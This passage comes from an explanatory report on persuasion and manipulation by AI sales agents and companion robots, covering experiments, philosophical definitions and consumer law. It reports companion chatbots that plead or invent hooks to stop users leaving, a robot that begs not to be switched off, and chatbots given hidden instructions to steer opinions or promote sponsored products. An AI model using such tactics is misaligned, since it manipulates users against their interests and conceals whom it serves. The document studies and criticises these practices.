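Pressure can drive users away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from a made-up company and read one exchange in which the user said goodbye. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Begging the user to stay or grabbing their arm made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. Demanding an answer had a similar but smaller effect.

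The "one more thing" reply had no detectable negative effect on any of these measures, even though it kept people in the chat the longest. A company that tested all five replies and kept the most profitable would probably choose this one, and would get few complaints to suggest that anything was wrong.

However, the experiment may have understated the backlash against the milder tactics. The neutral reply this time was "Okay. That's all for now", which is rather curt for a companion, and people who read it put their intention to quit at 46 out of 100. A warmer farewell might have lowered that number and made the manipulative replies look worse by comparison. Participants also reacted to a single imagined exchange, and a tactic that seems harmless once could become irritating when it follows every goodbye.

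Some people who had talked with Jessie complained unprompted. One posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others described the chatbot as clingy or possessive, and one compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide. People with such memories may find a pleading companion upsetting for reasons that an average rating doesn't capture.

### A robot that begs to stay on

A physical robot can object to being switched off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this on 85 people in Germany, nearly all students, in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Each participant spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot. It joked and talked about its birthday with half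 of the participants and stuck to the task with the rest.

A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and asked them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Participants who switched the robot off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not.

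Some participants left the robot on out of pity or because they did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about pressing the wrong thing. A plea can therefore work on people who don't believe the robot feels anything. Participants lost nothing by leaving it on, so the result is a poor guide to whether a plea would persuade someone to keep paying for a subscription.

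The friendly manner made no significant difference to how many people switched the robot off. People liked the sociable robot better, but when it pleaded they hesitated for only 6.2 seconds on average, compared with 14.4 for the businesslike one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's emotional plea clashed with people's impression of it as a plain machine. A few people who waited very long also raised the 14.4-second average considerably. As with Jessie, a plea seemed to have an effect even without much rapport, but ten minutes with a robot is too short to show how people would respond to one they had lived with.

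### Does the influence build up?

A shopping assistant or companion app might talk with the same person for years, and small influences could accumulate. The best test of this so far concerns a political opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general chatbot with web search and voice, and recruited voters from three US states to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

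For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions allowed this only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

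Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from −1.6 to +3.7 points. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

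The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people, because it brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and four in ten people never saw it mentioned. When it did bring up the subject, the median length was 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received a covert argument, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

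There was no clear sign that the effects of persuasion built up over time. The weekly surveys showed no upward trend. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. However, the difference was about one conversation, and the chatbot made its case two or three times in two months, far less often than the tireless persuader Fogg had in mind.

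The influence may also have faded between mentions. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had given it one in the week before. These groups differed in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits other evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effects of both AI and human persuaders shrank substantially within months, and that an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. Fading would also make the comparison between 1 and 21 points somewhat unfair, since people gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert one.

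The covert approach also made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were about 0.13 points on five-point scales. Users trusted the altered chatbot about as much as the other participants trusted the ordinary version, and sent about as many messages, though the researchers were paying everyone to use the chatbot.

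### What this means for selling

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a general chatbot could sell much by slipping brand names into conversations about other things. It would rarely have a chance to mention most products, and users might start to look for alternatives to it.

A shopping assistant doesn't have this problem, because customers come to it to talk about products. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment closer to this situation. Before the main test, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but it suggests that a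 slanted chatbot has much more influence when the user is already discussing the subject.

The fading of persuasion protects voters more than shoppers, because a political opinion has to last until election day to affect a vote, while a customer can buy something before the conversation ends. In the book experiments, a single session changed what many people chose. A customer who is no longer convinced a week later has already paid and would have to return the product to get the money back.

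These results also suggest that a seller would gain more from good timing than from constant repetition. A program can wait for months at almost no cost and make its pitch on the day a customer starts looking for a new washing machine. Human salespeople can't do this because they can't watch every customer.

### Agents that make the first move

An agent can use that timing only if it can start the conversation. Personal agents such as OpenAI's dots can already do this, and most people would be glad to hear from one about a refund they could claim. But a seller could use the same ability to promote a sponsored product, and on Amazon's text-message service that promotion would appear among messages from friends.

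Velez and colleagues provide some evidence that invitations can help a chatbot raise a topic with more users. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Over the next three weeks, the share rose to 60%. The researchers estimate that it would have taken 11 more weeks to reach as many people at the earlier pace. Users remained free to ignore the suggestions, and the chatbot's arguments still had little effect.

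Unrequested contact also interrupts the person who receives it. Studies of computer users have found that even a very short interruption can disrupt what someone is doing, and that it can lower their performance even if they ignore it. An assistant that sends ten useless messages for every useful one could therefore leave its user worse off even if it sells them nothing.

An uninvited approach can drive a shopper away. The business school NEOMA (2026) describes a series of controlled experiments by Xingming Yang, Marion Garnier and Souad Djelassi on robots that approach shoppers as a salesperson would. People found a robot's approach more intrusive than a human's, possibly because a robot's movements are harder to predict. The intrusion made them less inclined to ask for advice and more inclined to leave the store. A human salesperson nearby made people feel safer but did not make the robot's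 approach feel less intrusive.

The experiments measured what people felt and intended, so they don't show how many sales a pushy robot would lose. But in the free-chocolate trial by Tonkin's group, which did measure behaviour, actively approaching shoppers worked for the human but backfired for the robot. A machine may be able to persist with little effort, but people seem to tolerate less persistence from it than from a salesperson, at least when they can see the machine approaching.

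Shoppers in Yang's experiments responded better to a robot that stayed where it was or helped only when asked. They were also more satisfied when they had a clear chance to decline, so a shop that wants repeat customers has a commercial reason to let them refuse. That reason is weaker for an agent on a phone, because it takes up no physical space and can hint that it has more to say without seeming to get in anyone's way.

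## When does persuasion become manipulation or deception?

The persuasive book assistant steered most people without their noticing, while a companion openly begged users to stay. Critics call both manipulation. A definition that requires secrecy would exclude every agent that pressures customers openly, and one that covers every appeal to feeling would include a friendly greeting. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, but each fits some familiar case poorly.

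### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily discover it. The weakness may be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or specific to one person, such as a particular fear or money trouble.

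One argument for defining manipulation as hidden influence compares it with persuasion and coercion. Someone who hears a reason can weigh it, and someone who faces a threat knows what is forcing them to act. Either person can explain afterwards why they acted. People who discover a hidden influence feel played, because they did not understand their own motives at the time. The digital speaker that copied students' head movements fits this definition well, since students who didn't notice the copying could not allow for it.

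Open emotional pressure is the main counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) notes that people commonly count guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, even though the targets usually know what is going on. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, for example, is open about both the method and the aim.

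Susser and colleagues anticipated this objection. They suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one, and they argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account. A clumsy flatterer may be failing to hide the influence, but the teenager isn't trying to hide anything. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always cancel it. Some people left the robot switched on out of pity, even though it pleaded openly. Susser and colleagues could answer that these people simply decided to be kind.

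Another philosopher, Radim Belohrad, argues instead that manipulators hide their motives. On this view, a companion app manipulates its user if its character claims to be lonely when the real motive is the company's wish for longer sessions. This definition covers many more sales tactics, but still excludes the case of the teenager.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, because it seems to be the opposite of giving someone reasons. Their clearest example is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without any thought. But real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker, and ordinary manipulation gives its targets plenty to think about, as when someone being guilt-tripped deliberates for what may be hours.

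A looser definition treats any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation, which covers too much. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and a smart suit is poor evidence of how someone will do a job, yet few people would call either manipulative. Defenders can reply that fear of smoking is a reasonable response, but they then have to explain which emotions are reasonable, and the definition was supposed to settle that question. The definition would also make a pleasant synthetic voice manipulative, along with good lighting in a showroom, since neither gives customers a reason to buy a washing machine.

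### Faulty states of mind

In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of certain standards. On his account, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation.

On this account, Shakespeare's Iago is a manipulator because he gives Othello false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and misplaced rage. The account also separates fair emotional appeals from unfair ones by whether the emotion fits the facts. Appealing to fear of smoking is fair because smoking is dangerous, but making a shopper anxious about missing the last washing machine is unfair when the warehouse is full of them.

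Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an act is manipulative. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives that name to definitions like Noggle's, which judge the act by the influencer's own standards. Under such definitions, a salesman who sincerely overrates a camera is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers ask whether the customer's resulting belief is in fact faulty. The difference matters for LLMs because it is hard to tell whether an LLM sincerely believes its own sales talk.

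Nagging is also a problem for this account. A parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging may be right that it will stop and may reasonably be tired of it. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such cases, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. But the parent may have judged correctly that a quiet house was worth buying the phone for.

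### Pressure

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best and could still refuse, but takes it to keep on good terms with the doctor. Faden and colleagues place manipulation here, between persuasion and coercion, where refusing has unwelcome consequences that fall short of coercion.

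This account describes nagging and pleading well but misses Iago, who applies no such pressure. Most of its defenders accept that pressure is only one form of manipulation. The account still needs a limit, because otherwise it would count a gym that openly charges a cancellation fee as manipulative. In 1978, Joel Rudinow suggested that pressure is manipulative when someone aims it at a weakness they think the target has. His full definition covers both deception and playing on a weakness, so it is close to the working definition used so far. It handles most of the examples but does not explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

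In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another because each has some features from a list, such as exploiting a vulnerability or being hard to see through, though there may be no feature they all share. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to, and whether that feature is really a problem. This approach is practical for sales agents. Disclosure at least addresses a complaint about secrecy, but telling users that a companion agent is about to beg would not reduce the pressure on them.

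Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. A friend might use guilt to stop someone returning to an abusive partner, and most people would forgive this but still wish that honest argument had been enough. Similarly, a customer can fairly object to an assistant's methods even if they enjoy the book it talked them into buying.

### When nobody planned it

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional, a requirement that is hard to apply to software. For example, a company might let an algorithm test thousands of messages and select those that keep users engaged longest. The selected messages may include guilt trips that no employee wrote or approved.

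Some philosophers would say this only resembles manipulation. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether a method shows people real reasons to act. A company that picks messages only by how much revenue they bring in fits that description even if it never planned to make anyone feel guilty, so Klenk's account may suit automated selling best.

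*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used an LLM to search conversations about public policy for manipulative cues. The LLM found them in 30.3% of responses when researchers had explicitly steered the models towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had not. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt. These figures count open appeals, which Susser and colleagues would not regard as successful manipulation. Counting cues is also a poor way to estimate a model's influence, because the cues had a mixed relationship with changes in people's beliefs.

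### Three kinds of robot deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, uses a broader definition of deception than the one given at the start. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and when this serves some further end of the robot's or of someone else's. The signal may be a sentence, a gesture or a face, and it does not have to be literally false. Danaher divides robot deception into three kinds:

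- External state deception gives a misleading impression of the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away while another camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks the usual rules about lying can deal with false claims about the world, and that false signs of feeling are usually not deception. Danaher worries most about robots that conceal their abilities, especially those sold as friends. Friends owe each other loyalty, so a companion that secretly collects information against its user's interests commits a kind of betrayal. A robot that makes coffee has no such relationship with its user, but it is less clear whether a household assistant that also sells things does.

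Danaher judges each of these cases by asking whose aims the signals serve. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with a handsome man whose letters Cyrano has written. A customer who warms to a sales robot is in a similar position, because the company decides what the robot's friendliness is for.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 ordinary people about the three kinds of deception. Each participant read one short story and judged the robot in it.

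| Story | Called it deceptive | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 55% | 62 | 23 |
| A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house | 73% | 78 | −75 |
| A robot shop worker says it will be sore from carrying a couch | 55% | 60 | −39 |

People called the robot's false claim of soreness deceptive as often as they called an outright lie deceptive, which counts against the idea that everyone sees such talk as harmless pretence. They also agreed with Danaher that the concealed camera was worst. But the stories differ in more than the kind of deception. The lie spared a sick woman pain, and most guests would be angry if a person secretly filmed them. Four in five readers of the filming story thought someone besides the robot was being deceptive, usually the owner of the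 house, compared with about a quarter or fewer for each of the other two stories.

### Does "I missed you" deceive anyone?

A shop robot or companion app might tell a returning customer, "I missed you." The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whose view is that "simulated love is never love", objects to such messages because they suggest a mutual relationship where none exists.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a machine can deceive people even if its makers never meant it to. Birds avoid the harmless viceroy butterfly because it looks like the distasteful monarch, though the viceroy has no intention of deceiving them. Some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby. Sharkey and Sharkey therefore focus on what the user believes and whether that belief causes harm. On this view, a robot can deceive a lonely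 customer who believes it cares and buys what it recommends, even if its designer meant well.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, instead compares these illusions to stage magic, in which the magician and the audience create the illusion together. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*, draw on a similar comparison with puppets. People can talk to a puppet as a character while knowing that someone else controls it. This could explain why a robot's apology affects people who also tell researchers that a robot can't be benevolent.

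Danaher defends simulated feeling in another way. Nobody can look into a partner's mind, so people judge love by how the partner behaves. Danaher would apply the same test to robots. By that test, warm words aren't false merely because a machine produced them, but they are misleading if they conflict with the rest of its behaviour, as when a companion professes affection but keeps acting against the user's interests.

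A user would find that test hard to apply. Suppose an app sends "I missed you" to everyone who has been away for three days. Each user sees only their own conversation, where the message looks sincere, and only the company can see the rule that triggered it.

Both sides also recognise that the theatre comparison has limits. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that informed adults can enjoy a robot's performance, but doubt that young children or people with dementia can take part on the same terms. Cameron and colleagues note that laboratory volunteers are willing to play along because they trust the researchers and can leave at any time. Workers who distrust the employer that brought in a robot may find the robot's apologies hollow. Similarly, a customer who came in for toothpaste has not agreed to take part in a performance.

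Some critics say the illusion affects even people who know it is an illusion. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, point out that viewers form attachments to film characters they know to be fictional. Defenders can fairly reply that someone who cries at a film has not been deceived about whether the characters exist. Likewise, a user who knows that the companion doesn't miss anyone is not deceived about its feelings. The message may still manipulate that user if it influences a purchase through a feeling unrelated to the product.

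A robot's show of feeling may also create a false belief about the company. Cameron and colleagues argue that people who trust a robot are really trusting whoever put it there, and that a robot's apparent kindness encourages them to think well of that person or organisation. If a shop robot says "I missed you", customers may think the shop cares about them, even if none of them believes the robot has feelings. That impression is misleading if the shop wrote the line to win back lapsed customers and treats them no better. An investigator could check this from the shop's records without settling whether machines can feel.

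### Can people consent to social robots?

Berzuk and colleagues question whether users who knowingly take part have consented to whatever influence the robot has. Under the legal and medical principle of informed consent, people should understand what they are agreeing to. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that users know enough, or that knowing more would let them respond rationally.

Their first doubt is well founded. A human salesperson can see that a customer looks tired, but a robot could measure small facial movements with high-speed cameras and search the customer's public social media while it talks, without showing any sign of doing so. In one experiment Berzuk and colleagues cite, users gave nearly 30% more of their time to a robot that adapted its script to their cultural background. People who don't know that a robot can tailor its approach this way can't meaningfully agree to it.

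The evidence for doubting that knowledge helps is weaker. Berzuk and colleagues argue that social responses may be rooted in biology, and cite infants who follow a robot's gaze. Their argument resembles Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds socially to machines, which Heyselaar's replication did not support. Students in the mock job interview also responded less socially when they believed the interviewer was a computer. Information can evidently change behaviour, though perhaps not enough. Even if people can't help smiling back at a robot, they may still be able to refuse a warranty it tries to sell them.

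Cameron and colleagues suggest that users help decide which simulated social behaviours they will accept. A customer might agree to a cheerful voice but not to the robot claiming to be lonely. These separate choices would be more informative than a single agreement to use the robot, provided the customer could change them later and still get the same service.

### Rules for people who design persuaders

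Computer scientists began writing ethical rules for persuasive machines before LLMs existed. *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, a 1999 article by Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander, was one of the first calls to examine the subject, according to Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology*. Its best-known principle is a golden rule that designers should not try to persuade users of anything they themselves would not want to be persuaded of. Other principles require designers to take responsibility for reasonably foreseeable effects, to avoid misinforming users, and to disclose their motives and methods unless doing so would undermine an otherwise ethical goal.

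Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander justified most of these principles by their consequences rather than treating them as absolute commands. They suggested using the principles as risk factors, so that a design becomes more suspect with each one it violates.

The golden rule gives shoppers rather weak protection because it covers what users are persuaded to do but not the method. A designer might be content with a $7 novel, and so could approve an assistant that steers people towards one. A ban on misinformation would also miss most of the book assistant's techniques, since the assistant seldom said anything demonstrably false. The disclosure principle does better, because the assistant had instructions to conceal its promotion. But a company could satisfy much of that principle with a "Sponsored" label, which gave book buyers little protection.

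Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* lists six reasons why machine persuaders need ethical scrutiny of their own:

- Their novelty can hide their persuasive purpose.
- They benefit from computers' reputation for being reliable and fair.
- They can persist without tiring.
- They control which responses the user can give.
- They can affect a user's emotions without being affected in return.
- They cannot take responsibility for the harm they cause.

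The android that let shirt buyers answer only yes shows how far a system can control its users' responses. LLM assistants let customers type whatever they like, though the company still controls which products the assistant mentions. The role of novelty is harder to judge. *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology* repeats the concern that novelty can hide a product's purpose, applying it to AI products, but a purpose can stay hidden long after the technology has become familiar.

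An emotional imbalance remains between users and programs. Berzuk and colleagues note that people in conversation normally expect to influence each other. A salesperson who makes a customer cry may feel ashamed and stop, but a program won't stop unless someone designs it to. As for responsibility, according to UX Magazine's *towards an ethics of persuasion*, Fogg advised people judging a persuasive technology to list everyone with a stake in it. For a shopping assistant, the list would include the makers of rival products, who lose sales when it describes their goods badly.

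### What users object to

For *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023), Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek surveyed 80 English-speaking smartphone owners in August 2022 about times when an automated system had spoken to them in a way they disliked. Eleven respondents then switched on their app notifications for about a week, recorded the annoying ones in a diary, and discussed them in interviews and workshops. The researchers identified four manipulative tactics in the answers.

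| Tactic | Survey respondents who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being pushy | 26% | A self-checkout machine keeps repeating its orders |
| Playing on emotions | 21% | An app says it will miss a departing user |
| Mothering | 8% | A phone tells its owner to wind down for bed |
| Being passive-aggressive | 6% | A language app remarks that the user is ignoring its mascot |

These tactics are all visible, so they fit the pressure account better than the hidden-influence account. However, the study could not have found hidden influence by asking people, because they can't report an influence they never noticed. The percentages measure how many people mentioned each tactic, not how often apps use it or whether it works.

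Knowing that a machine has no feelings did not make people more tolerant. One respondent reasoned that since everybody knows this, any human-like qualities "must be a kind of manipulation". Of the survey respondents, 39% complained about systems that obviously faked understanding or concern. One interviewee directly rejected the role that users have in the puppet comparison, saying, "I don't want to play make-believe with something".

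Another 35% disliked an unsuitable tone, including unearned familiarity such as the use of their name. Alberts and colleagues class this mainly as bad design, because it puts users off without necessarily steering them. Most of the complaints concerned scripted messages from before ChatGPT, and the survey specifically asked for bad experiences. One workshop group thought a human-like manner was more appropriate in home assistants and companion robots for the elderly, so people may accept a tone from a companion that they would resent at a checkout.

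### Four sales agents

The table compares the accounts by applying them to four agents of the kinds described so far. It uses the looser version of bypassing reason, because all four agents rely on some thought from the customer.

| Agent | Hidden influence | Bypasses reason | Faulty state of mind | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that describes rival products flatly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
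| Companion that pleads with the user to stay | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop robot that greets customers by name | Depends on how it knows the name | Yes, mildly | Only if customers misread the greeting | No |
| Sales character with a false claim to expertise | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

The assistant's customers compare products sensibly, but they rely on lopsided descriptions and so underrate the rival products. This is the kind of fault Noggle has in mind. A "Sponsored" label reveals the motive, but customers might still not realise that a dull sentence about another book is part of the sales pitch.

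Whether the assistant also deceives customers depends on what they expect. Customers don't expect a car dealer to praise a competitor's cars. But Amazon likens its assistant to an expert personal shopper, and customers may reasonably expect a personal shopper to describe all the options fairly. An assistant that violates this expectation for a sponsor's benefit deceives by Danaher's definition, even if everything it says is true.

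The accounts disagree most about the pleading companion. It clearly exerts pressure by making it awkward to leave, but it hides very little. It also counts as manipulation on Noggle's account, because pity is misplaced when software cannot suffer. As De Freitas and colleagues expected after so brief an acquaintance, guilt did not explain why people stayed with Jessie, but Noggle's definition includes failed attempts to produce misplaced guilt. The companion that claims to have "one more thing" to say is harder to classify. Curiosity is a fitting response if the companion has something to say, but a faulty one if the hook was invented to delay the user.

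Greeting customers by name is the mildest of the four. It may make them feel welcome without giving them a reason to buy, much as a smart suit helps a job applicant. If they gave the shop their names when they joined a loyalty scheme, they can work out how the robot knows them. If the robot recognised their faces without their knowledge, the greeting at least reveals an ability they did not expect. A robot that adjusted its offers without revealing that it recognised them would be more deceptive, though customers would probably find it less creepy.

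The sales character is easiest to judge when it claims expertise it lacks. If a "wine expert" has no special knowledge of wine, customers are misled about how far to trust it. Danaher tolerates simulated feeling, but his reasoning would not excuse false expertise, because expertise shows in performance and the character's advice would eventually show that it is not an expert.

The judgement is harder when the character has real expertise in wine but a vineyard pays for its recommendations. Its title of expert is accurate, and its facts may be too. A customer who knows about the payment can allow for it, as people do with a salesperson on commission. A customer who thinks the character is an independent adviser has a false belief, which the title helps to sustain.

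## How do law and design protect users?

Consumer law mostly covers sellers who mislead customers about something that matters to their choice, or who press them so hard that they cannot choose freely. It doesn't settle what counts as manipulation. Several newer laws also require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. All of these rules are hard to apply to a shopping assistant that is friendly, openly a machine and accurate in every sentence, but describes a sponsor's products more warmly than the rest.

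### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC enforces it, and customers cannot sue under it. To prove deception, the agency has to show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

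The FTC can also charge a company with unfairness, which does not require a false impression. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The case would be weak against a companion app that delays a departing user by a minute, because the injury is small and the user can close the app. It would be stronger if the app's pleas to stay kept lonely users paying for months.

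A shop that gave its assistant the hidden instructions from the book experiments would take a serious legal risk, because most buyers would want to know about the instructions. FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know if a chatbot is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship. A "Sponsored" label would make deception harder to prove, even though labels had little clear effect on what people chose. The FTC would then have to argue that accurate but dull descriptions of the rival books were misleading in themselves.

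The law also tolerates some exaggeration. Heckman and Wobbrock explain that salespeople can "sales puff" without liability, because a reasonable customer is expected to discount a merchant's praise of its own goods. An assistant that calls a novel the most gripping mystery of the year is probably puffing, but if it says the novel won three awards, it has made a claim that someone can check.

This tolerance assumes that customers know they are listening to a merchant. That assumption is fair for an android selling shirts at a counter, but much less so for an assistant that a platform presents as a personal shopper. Heckman and Wobbrock wrote only that the tolerance "arguably" extends to sales characters.

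An animated agent's gesture can amount to a claim about a product. Heckman and Wobbrock imagine an animated version of a famous golfer swinging a club with a visible brand name. Customers might conclude that the real golfer recommends the brand, and the company could face legal action if the golfer never uses it. A nondescript character demonstrating the same club would not imply an endorsement.

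Past FTC cases mostly concerned cruder methods. In 2016 the dating site Ashley Madison paid $1.6 million to settle charges by the FTC and several states, including that it had lured customers with fake profiles of women. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel.

The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the same month. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the owner of Character.ai, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The agency can use this kind of inquiry to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

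A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), it concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, but the first news reports described no specific conduct. The agency later sent subpoenas, which CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* linked to safety failures, so the investigation is weak evidence that the FTC is pursuing biased recommendations.

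### Laws that make a machine identify itself

Other laws require disclosure that an agent is a machine. They differ in which agents they cover, and two exclude ordinary customer-service bots.

| Law | Agents covered | What users must learn | Does it cover a shop's assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (July 2019) | Bots that try to bring about a sale or influence a vote | That the account is a bot, if the operator wants protection from liability | Yes |
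| New York's companion law (November 2025) | Companions that remember users and ask about their feelings unprompted | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | Not if it only gives product information or customer service |
| California's companion law (January 2026) | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person might think it human | Not if the company uses it only for customer service |
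| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | AI systems that deal directly with people | That they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Yes |

As enacted, California's 2019 bot law requires proof that the operator intended to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, and did so to deceive them about the content of the message in order to make a sale. An operator that never mentions whether the bot is artificial might escape liability. The law also doesn't cover the reverse case, in which a voice actor speaks through a shop robot and denies being human.

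The two companion laws mainly address safety. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California also requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are children. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people who have suffered an injury can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they can do so without waiting for a regulator.

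Neither law forbids a companion app to plead when its user says goodbye, so an app could remind users every three hours that it is a machine and still object each time they try to leave. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictably timed rewards meant to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

The exemption for customer service may become harder to apply. A household assistant that sells detergent, remembers the children's names and asks how the owner's day went does more than customer service. Whether it counts as a companion would depend on how well it can sustain a relationship. A company could avoid the question by keeping its shopping assistant separate from its friendly one.

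### What existing European law covers

The European Union's broadest rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive, describes it as a general safety net. The directive applies before, during and after a purchase, and binds all traders that target EU consumers, wherever they are based.

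It forbids misleading statements and omissions, as well as aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence. An authority doesn't have to prove intent, but it normally has to show that the practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A controlled comparison like the book experiments could supply much of this proof.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to prove that they affected customers. One is showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher position. A court could reasonably treat an assistant's reply to "find me a quiet dishwasher" as search results, although the list predates LLM assistants. Another banned practice is advertising that directly urges children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. In Europe, the bakery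 robot that told children a certain bread was brilliant would have come close to breaking this ban, and saying "ask your mother to buy one" would have broken it.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from using interfaces that materially impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions, as CGI, a professional body for corporate governance, notes. But the rule does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, so it adds less protection than its wording suggests.

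The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the most direct ban on manipulation. Its Article 5 has applied since February 2025. An authority has to establish four things:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
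- This leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the official help desk for the Act says both bans may be relevant to the design of AI agents.

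Most biased shopping advice would probably fail the last condition, because a reader steered to another $7 novel suffers no significant harm. A character like Astrology Ally, which uses a user's attachment to sell investment advice, would be much more likely to meet that condition if the user lost their savings. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the recitals to the Act state that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

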